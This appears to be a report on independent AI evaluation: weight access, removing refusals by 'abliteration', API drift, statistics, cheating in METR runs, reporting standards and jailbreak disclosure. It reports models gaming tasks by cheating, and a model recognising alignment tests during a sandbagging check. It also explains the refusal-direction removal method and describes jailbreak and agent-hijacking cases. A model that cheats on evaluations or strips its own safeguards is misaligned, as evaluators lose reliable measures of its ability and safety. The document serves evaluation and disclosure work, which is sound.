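Evaluators who have the weights can also train the model further. A model may do badly on a task because it lacks the ability or because the prompts didn't bring it out. If its score rises sharply after a little training on similar tasks, the model could probably do more than the original prompts showed. Some providers offer fine-tuning through an API, but they control the process and can reject the data. With downloaded weights, evaluators choose the data themselves and can inspect the trained model.

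Evaluators who want to measure a dangerous ability can also remove a downloadable model's refusals themselves, which gives them an approximate helpful-only version. With a closed model, they would need the developer to supply a helpful-only version.

The best-known method, which people call "abliteration", relies on a finding by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 downloadable chat models. An activation is a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. The researchers averaged a model's activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference gives a direction, r, which they scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from each activation x as the model ran:

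x′ = x − (r · x) r

The term r · x measures how far the activation points in the refusal direction, and subtracting that component leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The models then largely stopped refusing. An evaluator can make the same change permanently by editing the weights. The edit may also damage other abilities, so a careful evaluator would run ordinary benchmarks before and after making it.

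CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without removing its refusals. The model refused most of a private set of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI added a publicly known jailbreak. But it never refused during 10 tasks that involved building working exploits for software flaws, probably because those tasks did not state a malicious purpose. CAISI notes that people can use abliteration and other methods to remove a downloadable model's refusals, so its results are a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

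That choice matters most in biology. CAISI's biology test measured whether the model answered sensitive questions and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were accurate. The results show how GLM-5.2's safeguards compare with those of other models, but give little information about how much the model could help someone make a biological weapon once its refusals were removed.

As a worst case, OpenAI studied whether a malicious user could fine-tune its gpt-oss models to reach "High" capability, a level defined in OpenAI's own safety framework, in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. Outside assessors reviewed the study but did not repeat it. Over several weeks, OpenAI gave them details of the training method and records of the test runs, and it changed the final training process in response to their recommendations.

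Now that the weights are public, outsiders can repeat the study without permission, but they still have to pay for it. They also can't download the models OpenAI tested, because it released only the ordinary gpt-oss models and not the versions it had trained to be harmful.

Outsiders can disprove a reassuring claim about a downloadable model more easily than they can confirm it. If a university group fine-tuned gpt-oss on a much smaller budget than OpenAI's and reached High capability, the result would show that OpenAI's estimate of the worst case was too low, but a failure would show only what a small budget could achieve.

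Some downloadable models are hard to run. Willison reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and that its files take up 1.56 terabytes. The eight NVIDIA H200 processors in a common server configuration have about 1.13 terabytes of memory in total, too little to hold the files. Many university groups would therefore have to test Kimi K3 through a hosting company, so they couldn't study its activations and would have to trust the company to run the right model.

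### What can change behind an API

A researcher who repeats a test through an API may not be testing the same system as before, even if the model's name has not changed. Several things could be different:

- The provider may have updated the model, its hidden instructions or its filters without an announcement.
- The provider may have compressed the model to run it more cheaply, usually by storing each weight with fewer bits. This is called quantisation, and it can change some answers.
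- The provider may have reduced the amount of reasoning the model does before it answers. If the provider hides or summarises the chain of thought, the researcher may see only a drop in the score.
- Safeguards may send some requests to another model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.
- The provider may have retired the version, as OpenAI did with the GPT-3.5 versions in the prime number test, which makes an exact repeat impossible.

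Many providers offer model versions with fixed, dated names. Using one reduces the risk that the model will change without notice, but the researcher still depends on the provider to keep that version available and not to change the software around it.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw it automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. They also want continuous automated checks for changes in how an API behaves or is configured. An outsider can run a simple version of these checks by sending the same prompts every week, but this detects only changes that affect the answers to those prompts.

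Downloadable models have the same problems when researchers reach them through an API. CAISI avoided them with GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights from Hugging Face and running them on its own cloud servers. It cautions that tests through Z.ai's API or another company's might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. CAISI's results therefore describe the model that someone would get by hosting it themselves, and may not apply to Z.ai's own service, which could have additional filters.

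### Is the provider serving the stated model?

If a model is downloadable, researchers can check a provider's service against their own copy. They have to compare many answers from each and test whether both sets could plausibly have come from the same model, because language models usually generate text partly at random and the same model can give different answers to the same question.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a method for this in *Model Equality Testing*. The researcher collects several answers to each prompt from the provider's API and several from a trusted copy of the weights. A formula then scores the similarity of any two answers, for instance by counting the positions at which their text matches. The researcher averages the similarity within each set and between the two sets, and calculates:

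D = (average similarity within the trusted set) + (average similarity within the API set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

If both sets come from the same model, answers should be about as similar across the sets as within them, so D should be close to zero. For example, if all three averages are 0.60, D is 0. If the similarity between the sets falls to 0.50 while the other two averages stay at 0.60, D rises to 0.20. To see how large D can get by chance, the researcher calculates it for many pairs of sets that both come from the trusted copy. If D for the API's answers exceeds 95% of these values, that is evidence that the provider is serving something different.

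Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had deliberately altered, for example by quantising them. With an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights.

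A positive result does not show that a provider is dishonest or that its version is worse, because the provider might have quantised the model, added a watermark or used different settings. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that text-only tests struggle to detect subtle changes. These tests can also miss a provider that mixes answers from the real model with answers from a cheaper one, so a negative result does not prove that the model is genuine. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each word is more sensitive, but many providers do not reveal them.

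Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model. They can save a set of answers today and compare them with new answers next month, which may reveal that something has changed. But if the provider was already serving a compressed model when outsiders saved the first set, this method can't detect the compression.

### When does a lower score mean that the model has changed?

Most evaluators track a benchmark score rather than the full distribution of a model's answers. Suppose an evaluator independently draws two sets of 500 questions from the same large pool, and a model gets 72% of the first set right in March and 68% of the second in June. The provider may have changed the model, or the June questions may have been a little harder for it.

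The standard error of the difference indicates how much the gap between two such scores would typically vary by chance:

√(0.72 × 0.28 / 500 + 0.68 × 0.32 / 500) ≈ 0.029

The standard error of the change is about 2.9 percentage points, so the 4-point drop is only about 1.4 standard errors. At the usual 5% level, a difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be treated as more than chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 9.7 points to a rise of 1.7, so the evaluator cannot conclude either that the model has become worse or that it has stayed the same.

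The test was too small to answer the question. If the model's true success rate had fallen from 72% to 68%, two runs of 500 questions would have produced a statistically significant drop only about 28% of the time. Researchers often aim for 80% power, which means detecting a real change of the expected size four times in five. The number of questions needed in each run is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.72 × 0.28 + 0.68 × 0.32) / 0.04² ≈ 2,050

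The evaluator would need about four times as many questions as before, and would have had to collect the larger March sample before knowing there was anything to investigate. By June the March version might no longer be available.

Using the same 500 questions both times can make a change much easier to detect, because the evaluator needs to count only the questions whose result changed. A fall from 72% to 68% means 360 correct answers in March and 340 in June. Suppose 30 questions went from right to wrong and 10 went from wrong to right. If the model had not changed, the 40 switches should have split about evenly. The difference of 20, divided by √40, is about 3.2 standard errors, which is strong evidence of a change.

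But if 110 questions had gone from right to wrong and 90 from wrong to right, the score would have fallen by the same 4 points and the evidence would be weak, because the difference of 20 is only 1.4 standard errors (20/√200). An evaluator who publishes the result for each question, not just the total, lets others make this calculation. Reusing questions also carries a risk because they may leak into the training data for the provider's next model and raise its score.

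Even strong evidence that a score has changed does not establish why. A 4-point drop could come from a safeguard that sends some requests to a weaker model, with no change to the main model. For example, if the main model gets 72% of the questions right, the weaker model gets 52%, and one request in five goes to the weaker model, the combined score is 0.8 × 72 + 0.2 × 52 = 68%. With saved weights, an evaluator could rule out this explanation by running the main model alone.

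### Why the same weights can give different scores

Saving a model's weights keeps only one part of a test constant. The wording of the prompt can affect scores as much as a moderate change to the model. When CAISI ran mathematics tests on GLM-5.2, it used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, which asks the model for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without that prompt, GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower with the same weights, a larger drop than the one in the worked example.

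An AI agent's test scores also depend on the software that lets the model use tools, and on how much text it may process before the test ends. CAISI reports that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software bugs, tend to be lower than those of other evaluators. It attributes this mainly to differences in prompts, agent software and budgets. Someone comparing CAISI's score for GLM-5.2 with another group's could easily mistake the effect of these differences for a change in the model.

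Evaluators also have to choose which version of the weights to run. GLM-5.2 has a 16-bit version and a compressed 8-bit one. CAISI ran the 8-bit version because Z.ai appeared to be serving it to its own users. That makes sense for a test meant to reflect ordinary use, but a researcher who downloaded the 16-bit version would be testing slightly different weights under the same model name.

Random sampling adds further variation. Evaluators can reduce it by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable next word, but even then the output can vary. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process several requests together, and the size of the group can affect the order of the additions. If two words are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change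 which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They sent the same prompt to one of the Qwen models 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. When they rewrote the calculations so that the number of requests processed together no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical. This change usually makes the model slower, and evaluators can make it only on servers they control, not through an API.

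The test may also be unavailable or change. PortBench is private, as are CAISI's tests of safeguards and of resistance to attackers who try to take over an AI agent, so nobody outside CAISI can repeat those results exactly, even with the same weights and hardware. CAISI also used AI models to grade some answers. If an evaluator's grading model runs behind an API, a change to that model may change the scores even when the tested model stays the same.

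CAISI guarded against some of these problems by first reproducing Z.ai's published scores on two public tests, one of graduate-level science and one of mathematics. This helped rule out setup errors and showed that using compressed weights had not noticeably reduced performance. The check was less informative about long agent tasks, because they have many more settings to match and Z.ai had published no cybersecurity scores for comparison.

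GLM-5.2 has received different scores on ExploitBench, a public test of building exploits for 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. CAISI reported a score of 21.4% in July, with a standard error of 0.9 points. UK AISI and CAISI reported 24% in their joint assessment of Kimi K3, last updated in August. They did not explain the difference, which could have come from the settings, the scoring or chance.

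## What should an evaluation report contain, and what should it leave out?

METR's June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave three very different figures for the model's 50% time horizon from the same runs, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
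|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Estimate is far beyond the range that the tasks measure reliably |

METR calculates a time horizon by fitting a curve to the results. It assumes a logistic relation between a model's chance of success and the length of the task, as *How to game the METR plot*, an online critique, explains. One way to write the relation is:

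chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. METR knows t and the outcome of every run, and finds the h and β that best fit these data.

For a strong model, h depends heavily on the longest tasks. If the model succeeds at nearly all of them, the curve reaches 50% beyond the data, so h is an extrapolation. This probably explains why h jumped to more than 270 hours when METR counted cheating as success. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which made the estimate highly uncertain. The top of its interval, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half years of full-time work.

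Each way of scoring a run in which the model cheated has a drawback. Counting the run as a failure can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success measures how well the model gets credit by any means, including cheating. Discarding it is safe only if the remaining tasks are a fair sample, and they won't be if the model cheats mostly on the hardest tasks. NIST guidance published in December 2025 suggests discarding such runs when they are rare and scoring them as failures when they are common, which is close to METR's practice.

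The choice mattered less in METR's earlier test of GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that the first estimate was roughly 13 hours and fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers identified the successes that came from cheating. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimates under the two rules differed more than twentyfold.

### What a reader needs to know

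A confidence interval is calculated under one scoring rule and doesn't cover uncertainty about which rule to use. Someone who saw only "11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40" would reasonably conclude that the true figure was probably below 40, without knowing that this depends on how cheating was scored. A report therefore needs to define cheating, state how many runs the definition affected and on which tasks, and give the result under other reasonable scoring rules.

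The report also has to state which version of the model the evaluator tested and what access they had. OpenAI gave METR both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, and a score from one may not apply to the other. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, which probably made cheating easier to spot. An evaluator who saw only the final answers might have missed some of the cheating and published a longer time horizon for the same model.

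A report should describe its elicitation, the prompts and tools an evaluator uses to bring out a model's ability, because elicitation can change both the score and the amount of cheating. It should also disclose the evaluator's ties to the developer, such as METR's NDA with OpenAI and OpenAI's right to review the text.

### How the main guidelines compare

Four sets of guidelines address much of what an evaluation report should contain and leave out. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed 28 criteria for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and nonprofits. A reviewer can give a report a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. The Canadian AI Safety Institute wrote *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published on the website of Canada's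 industry ministry (ISED). OpenAI's playbook, dated 29 May 2026, draws on the company's experience with outside evaluators.

The remaining guidelines come from a network of government institutes in nine countries and the European Union. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, lists what the members had agreed by then. Evaluations should be transparent and in principle repeatable, a report should describe each evaluation separately, and non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings. The members had not yet agreed on what evaluators should withhold or how flexible a report template should be.

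In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed a more practical document, *Best Practice*. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft US guideline that the government had opened for comment in CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

| Content of a report | STREAM | Canadian institute | OpenAI playbook | Network, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
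| Model version | Yes, and whether it matches the released version | Yes | Yes, with tools and safeguards | Yes, with the company serving it |
| Elicitation | Techniques in detail | Prompts and settings | Agent software, tools and full budget | Settings tried and reasons for the final choice |
| Uncertainty | Yes, with the number of runs | Confidence intervals in almost all cases | Not in its list | Yes |
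| Cheating | No separate criterion | Not mentioned | Checks made and their effect on the score | Advice on finding and preventing it |
| Conflicts of interest | Affiliations of test writers and graders | Yes | Not in its list | Not mentioned |

OpenAI gives the most developed advice on elicitation. It asks evaluators to say whether they are estimating the most a model can do, comparing models under equal conditions, or testing safeguards, because each needs a different set-up. To estimate maximum ability, evaluators should use the strongest credible tools and budget. OpenAI cites a UK AISI test of hacking skills in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the score was a lower bound on the model's ability.

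During elicitation, evaluators often try many prompts and keep the one that works best. The International Network warns that if they choose it using the same questions that produce the published score, they may overstate the model's ability. It suggests using two to five questions for initial exploration, then, as a starting point, 70–80% of the questions for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. On a 100-question test, this would leave only 20 to 30 questions for the published score, which may be too imprecise to be useful.

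The Canadian institute explains uncertainty with a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval is 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87% may be no better. ISED bases this on the overlap between the two models' intervals. Evaluators should preferably test the difference itself, because two intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant. The conclusion holds in this example because the gap of 4 points is only about 0.8 standard errors.

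OpenAI's list of what a report should contain omits the evaluator's relationship with the developer. This is a significant gap because OpenAI offers to pay its outside assessors and reviews some of their reports before publication. The list is strong on checks that a score is valid. OpenAI gives the example of Apollo Research, which tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform if high scores might block its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of samples from this test its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised the task as an alignment test. Apollo published both findings, so readers could see why the good result was weaker evidence than it looked.

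The guidelines barely cover some kinds of test. The network's July document excludes detailed guidance on AI agents, on testing how a model tends to behave, and on interpreting results, so METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol falls mostly outside it. OpenAI does not try to settle how to evaluate misalignment, and STREAM covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. The Canadian principles are broad enough to cover a controllability evaluation but give little detail on how to report one.

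A high STREAM score also doesn't mean the test was good. McCaslin and colleagues designed the standard to assess only reporting, so a badly designed evaluation can get full marks if the report describes it well enough for readers to notice its flaws.

### What developers' own reports left out

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to developers' reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose companies that already published an unusual amount of detail. Two analysts separately assessed most of the evaluations, all three authors resolved disagreements, and the companies could comment before the final version.

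Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met, fully or in part, by at least one report, but no report met the other seven. No report gave an example question or full details of elicitation, or specified a concrete result that would have disproved its conclusions. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the study measures what developers chose to include without the checklist.

OpenAI's report omitted the harder version of a test, which hid a real difference between two models. The test covers solving problems in virology experiments. On the easier version, in which the model picks one correct answer, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. On the harder version, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have been unable to distinguish them. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommended the harder version, but published this advice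 after OpenAI's report.

Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models and left out any comparison with people. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison is rough because the experts had taken the harder version of that test.

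### Results in incompatible formats

Readers also need to compare results from different sources, but leaderboards, system cards, papers and company blogs use different formats, and many give only the model's name, the benchmark's name and a score. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) measured how much information was missing.

They searched for papers that proposed ways of evaluating AI or reporting the results. They selected 52 of 748 candidates, extracted 730 recommendations from them and organised these into a reporting framework. They also interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists. They then applied part of the framework to public records of about 102,000 results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, from 30 organisations.

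Of 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a scoring measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. The limit on output length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation in the framework. For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' contained 16.6% on average.

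Independent checks were rare. For 98.2% of the pairs, only one party had reported a result. In 94 (51.9%) of 181 groups of scores that came from several organisations, the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold ignores chance variation, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

The 96.5% figure should also be read with care, because many records came from leaderboards or automatic converters, and a setting stated in a paper's appendix might not have reached the database. The figure is better evidence about the information that accompanies a score than about what evaluators originally wrote down.

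The proposed remedy is a common record that automated tools fill in from existing sources. It uses Every Eval Ever, a shared format and public collection of results that can import data from common testing software. Each score has a path that lists the family of tests, any larger index, the benchmark, the subset and the scoring measure. For example, the path for GPT-5's score of 0.994 "on MATH" shows that the score is accuracy on one part of MATH-500, as reported by Artificial Analysis. The format also treats "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4" as names for the same model.

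### Reasons to withhold part of a test

Publishing a test of dangerous abilities can reveal dangerous information. A question about making a biological weapon may come with a correct answer, and a transcript of a successful jailbreak shows readers how to repeat it. ISED recommends withholding both from the public, but sending jailbreak methods securely to the developer or to a trusted government institute that can use them to improve safety.

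Evaluators also withhold questions to prevent contamination, where a test becomes part of a model's training data. The model may then repeat memorised answers, and its score no longer indicates how it would handle a new problem. Some evaluators add a "canary string", a unique text that helps detect the test in training data, but this does not reliably keep the test out. Developers can also use published questions to generate similar ones for training. ISED therefore concludes that evaluators can substantially reduce the risk only by withholding a large proportion of the questions.

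An AI agent with internet access can find published answers during the test. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, NIST found three instances in which GPT-5 had solved a challenge with an answer from the web, and one in which o3 had.

Developers may be able to raise a score without seeing any of the questions. The critic of METR's method noted that the tests had only 14 samples in the range of task lengths that mattered most for leading models at the time. One or two extra successes could noticeably increase a model's time horizon. A developer who knew that the tasks in that range were mainly about cybersecurity and training machine-learning models could fine-tune a model on similar problems. METR has since expanded its set of tasks, which should make this harder.

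### The case for publishing everything

Outsiders find mistakes that evaluators miss, including two problems that scores alone would not have revealed. The bug-fixing test SWE-bench had a loophole that let agents find solutions in a project's version history. Because the organisers had published logs of the submissions, once the loophole was discovered other people could work out how it had affected the leaderboard. CAISI learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they were running SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while CAISI was allowing it.

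Secrecy can also hide flaws in a test. Readers who cannot see the questions have to trust the evaluator that the answer key is correct and that the questions are relevant to the danger they are meant to measure. McCaslin and colleagues point to the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for years while patients kept taking it. An AI developer that chooses which details of a safety test to publish has a similar opportunity to mislead.

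The argument for selective disclosure is that publication is irreversible. An evaluator who withholds too much can release more later, but one who publishes instructions for making a pathogen, or the questions from a secret test, can't make them secret again. Even UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), which describes the Canadian paper as "a case for maximum transparency", accepts that some material should stay private.

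The arguments for publishing and for withholding mostly apply to different parts of a report. Readers can catch many errors by checking the method, including the model version, settings, scoring rules and excluded runs. Most of the hazardous material is in the questions, answers and transcripts, so evaluators can usually withhold some of those and still publish the full method. In jailbreak studies, however, the method itself is hazardous.

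Evaluators have the weakest case for withholding details when their only concern is that a developer might game the test. Publishing the number and subjects of METR's long tasks could help a developer train for the test, but readers need those facts to judge how fragile the score is. METR could instead protect the test by adding tasks and replacing old ones, which wouldn't hide its weaknesses.

### Publishing part of a test

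The simplest compromise is to publish a sample. STREAM asks for at least one question and answer from every test, and allows evaluators to black out the dangerous parts. Its invented example hides the pathogen and the laboratory steps but shows what the question asks for, what equipment the model may assume is available, and how hard the question is compared with the rest of the test. Anthropic gave no example from its private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, so Reed and colleagues could not tell whether they required planning or only the recall of facts.

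Publishing a larger sample of questions lets an evaluator check for contamination. Suppose the evaluator divides a test at random, publishes one half and keeps the other private. If later models score 85% on the public half and 70% on the private half, and the test is large enough to rule out chance, exposure to the public questions probably raised their scores.

An evaluator who publishes a sample of questions may choose the best ones. Cryptographic hashes can help. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different string. An evaluator can publish a hash of each private question before running the test. If the evaluator later releases a question, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed. Anthropic uses hashes this way in its public ledger of software flaws found by its models.

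The evaluator should add random characters to each question before hashing it. Otherwise someone could guess a short question or answer, hash the guess and check whether the hashes match. Readers also can't judge a question's quality from its hash.

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes NoCherry, a system in which an institution first uses hashes to commit to all its test cases. A random number from a public "beacon", a service that regularly publishes such numbers, then determines which cases the institution must reveal. Because the number appears only after the commitment, the institution cannot arrange for its best cases to be chosen. NoCherry can commit to 100,000 items in 200 milliseconds, so computing time is not a serious obstacle. Its developers plan to use it for tests of video models but have not yet measured how well it works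 there.

Random sampling can find common faults but not rare ones. If a fraction f of a large test is faulty and reviewers see k random questions, the chance that they see at least one faulty question is:

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 5% of a test's questions are faulty, a random sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one faulty question, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. But developers can train on every question the evaluator reveals, so a test with only 100 questions could not be checked this way many times. For hazardous questions, the evaluator would have to show the sample to vetted reviewers instead of the public.

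Vetted reviewers can also examine a whole test. Under STREAM, a developer that withholds sensitive details can still satisfy a criterion by giving those details to an independent body, such as a government safety institute, and publishing that body's statement about them. The statement is much more useful to readers if the reviewers describe what they checked and where they disagreed than if they only confirm that the material is sound.

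Another option is for a trusted host to keep the test and run models on it. NIST (2026) has launched such a programme, AI Technology Evaluation, which initially covers quantum devices, genomics and video. According to NIST's *FAQs*, developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them on private data in a closed environment and publishes the results. This avoids sending the secret questions to the provider, which testing through a provider's API requires. But a developer that expects a poor result can decline to take part, and NIST cautions that results on its small number of datasets may not predict performance elsewhere.

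Some developers will not share a model's weights, and some owners of test data will not share the data. CAISI's *Announcement* (2026) describes a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for secure computing between organisations. They are looking for ways to run evaluations while keeping the model, the data or the benchmark confidential. Such methods could let an evaluator score a private model on a private test, but someone independent would still need to read at least a sample of the questions to judge whether they were worth asking.

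## Who should hear first when an evaluation finds a flaw?

An evaluator who finds a way past a model's safeguards has to decide whom to tell before deciding what to publish. The developer can't repair a weakness it hasn't heard about, and other companies' models may share it, but anyone who learns the method might misuse it. Under coordinated disclosure, a compromise used in software security, the finder tells those who can fix the flaw, gives them a limited time to act, and then tells the public. This works best when someone can still fix every copy of the product, as the provider of a model served through an API usually can.

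### How software security does it

The finder first sends the vendor a private report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw. The vendor acknowledges the report, confirms that the flaw is real and judges how serious it is. It then prepares a fix while both sides keep the details secret under an embargo. After a deadline, often about 90 days from the report, the finder may publish even if the vendor has done nothing. Publication usually comes with the fix and an entry in a public list such as CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), so that people who run the software know to update it.

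Without the deadline, a vendor could keep a finding secret by never finishing the repair. If several vendors share a flaw, a neutral body can run the process for all of them. The CERT Coordination Center, part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has done this since 1988, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026). It takes in reports, coordinates repairs with the affected vendors and publishes advisories.

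OpenAI (2025) follows most of these steps for security flaws in its own products. It aims to acknowledge a report within three business days, asks the finder to keep the flaw private while it works on a fix, and then agrees a timeline for disclosure. The policy sets no limit on how long the fix may take, although in a 2024 version of its reporting rules OpenAI aimed to authorise publication within 90 days. OpenAI reserves the right to publish flaws it finds in other people's software if it decides that this is in the public interest, but its policy doesn't give the same right to outsiders who report flaws to OpenAI.

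### When one provider can fix the model for everyone

The provider of an API-served model can change it for all users at once, so a short embargo can protect them all. The law firm Burges Salmon describes two flaws that CAISI found in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks online. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken over a user's session and impersonated them. CAISI's demonstration succeeded about half the time, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day.

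There can be little public record of these repairs. OpenAI generally assigns CVE entries to flaws in software that it distributes but not to flaws on its own servers. That policy is reasonable for customers, who don't have to install anything when OpenAI repairs a server. But an evaluator who tested the service before the repair may never learn that the results no longer describe it.

An embargo also depends on the provider answering. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper of the AI safety nonprofit MATS emailed xAI about a jailbreak that worked on a wide range of harmful requests. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. About ten months later, on 3 August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave disclosed the episode but not the method. This account comes only from the finder. Under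 a 90-day deadline, the public could have known in January 2026 that xAI had not answered a report of this kind.

A report on Claude Fable 5 had a much faster effect. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers found prompts that got past its safeguards and led it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on 12 June. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. It published its account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), on 30 June and restored access the next day. A new filter blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless requests than before. Anthropic's account gives no date for Amazon's original report.

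Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but it also showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first programme for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. She said the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The government had good reason to want early warning of a serious flaw, but there was no agreed way to tell a serious jailbreak from a minor one.

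Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Reviewers score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to put to use, and how easy it is to obtain. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets level 0 whatever its other scores. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the Amazon technique would probably have ranked near the bottom.

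### What developers' programmes accept

Most developers' reporting programmes are designed for security flaws, such as a way into another customer's account, and often don't cover safety flaws, such as a jailbreak that yields dangerous instructions. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no reporting channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI issues. Policies treated attacks that copy a model as in scope 90% of the time, but jailbreaks only 27% of the time. The researchers also compared the policies with a public database of AI incidents and found that most real incidents involved unsafe content, which vendors were less likely to accept reports about.

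The three developers below have separate programmes with quite different terms.

| Programme | What counts | Confidentiality | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Security flaws; jailbreaks excluded | Secret while OpenAI works on a fix | Reply within 3 business days; disclosure date agreed after the fix |
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of company information, evasion of account controls; jailbreaks excluded | Not stated in the announcement | Not stated in the announcement |
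| OpenAI, biology | Jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge | NDA | No publication date promised |
| Anthropic, security | Flaws in infrastructure and code; jailbreaks excluded | Secret until Anthropic confirms in writing | Reply within 3 business days; no deadline for publication |
| Anthropic, model safety | Broad jailbreaks on biological threats | NDA, even after the repair | Publication needs Anthropic's consent |
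| Anthropic, Fable 5 cyber | Cybersecurity jailbreaks | No NDA; finders may tell other affected developers | Publication date coordinated with Anthropic |
| Google, AI products | Data theft, harmful actions, model theft; jailbreaks excluded | Reasonable notice before publication | No fixed period stated |

OpenAI (2026) opened its safety programme to the public in March. The programme accepts attacks that hijack a user's agent through someone else's text only if the behaviour can be reproduced at least 50% of the time. An attack that worked one time in ten would not qualify, although a criminal could keep repeating it. In July OpenAI (2026) made its private biology programme permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000. The biology programme's NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications, according to the terms Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote.

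Participants in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* can earn up to $35,000 but may not disclose a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after it has fixed the flaw. In its security programme, Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. But researchers must wait for written confirmation, and Anthropic sets no deadline for giving it. The Fable 5 cyber programme, which pays nothing, has the terms closest to ordinary coordinated disclosure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the export controls.

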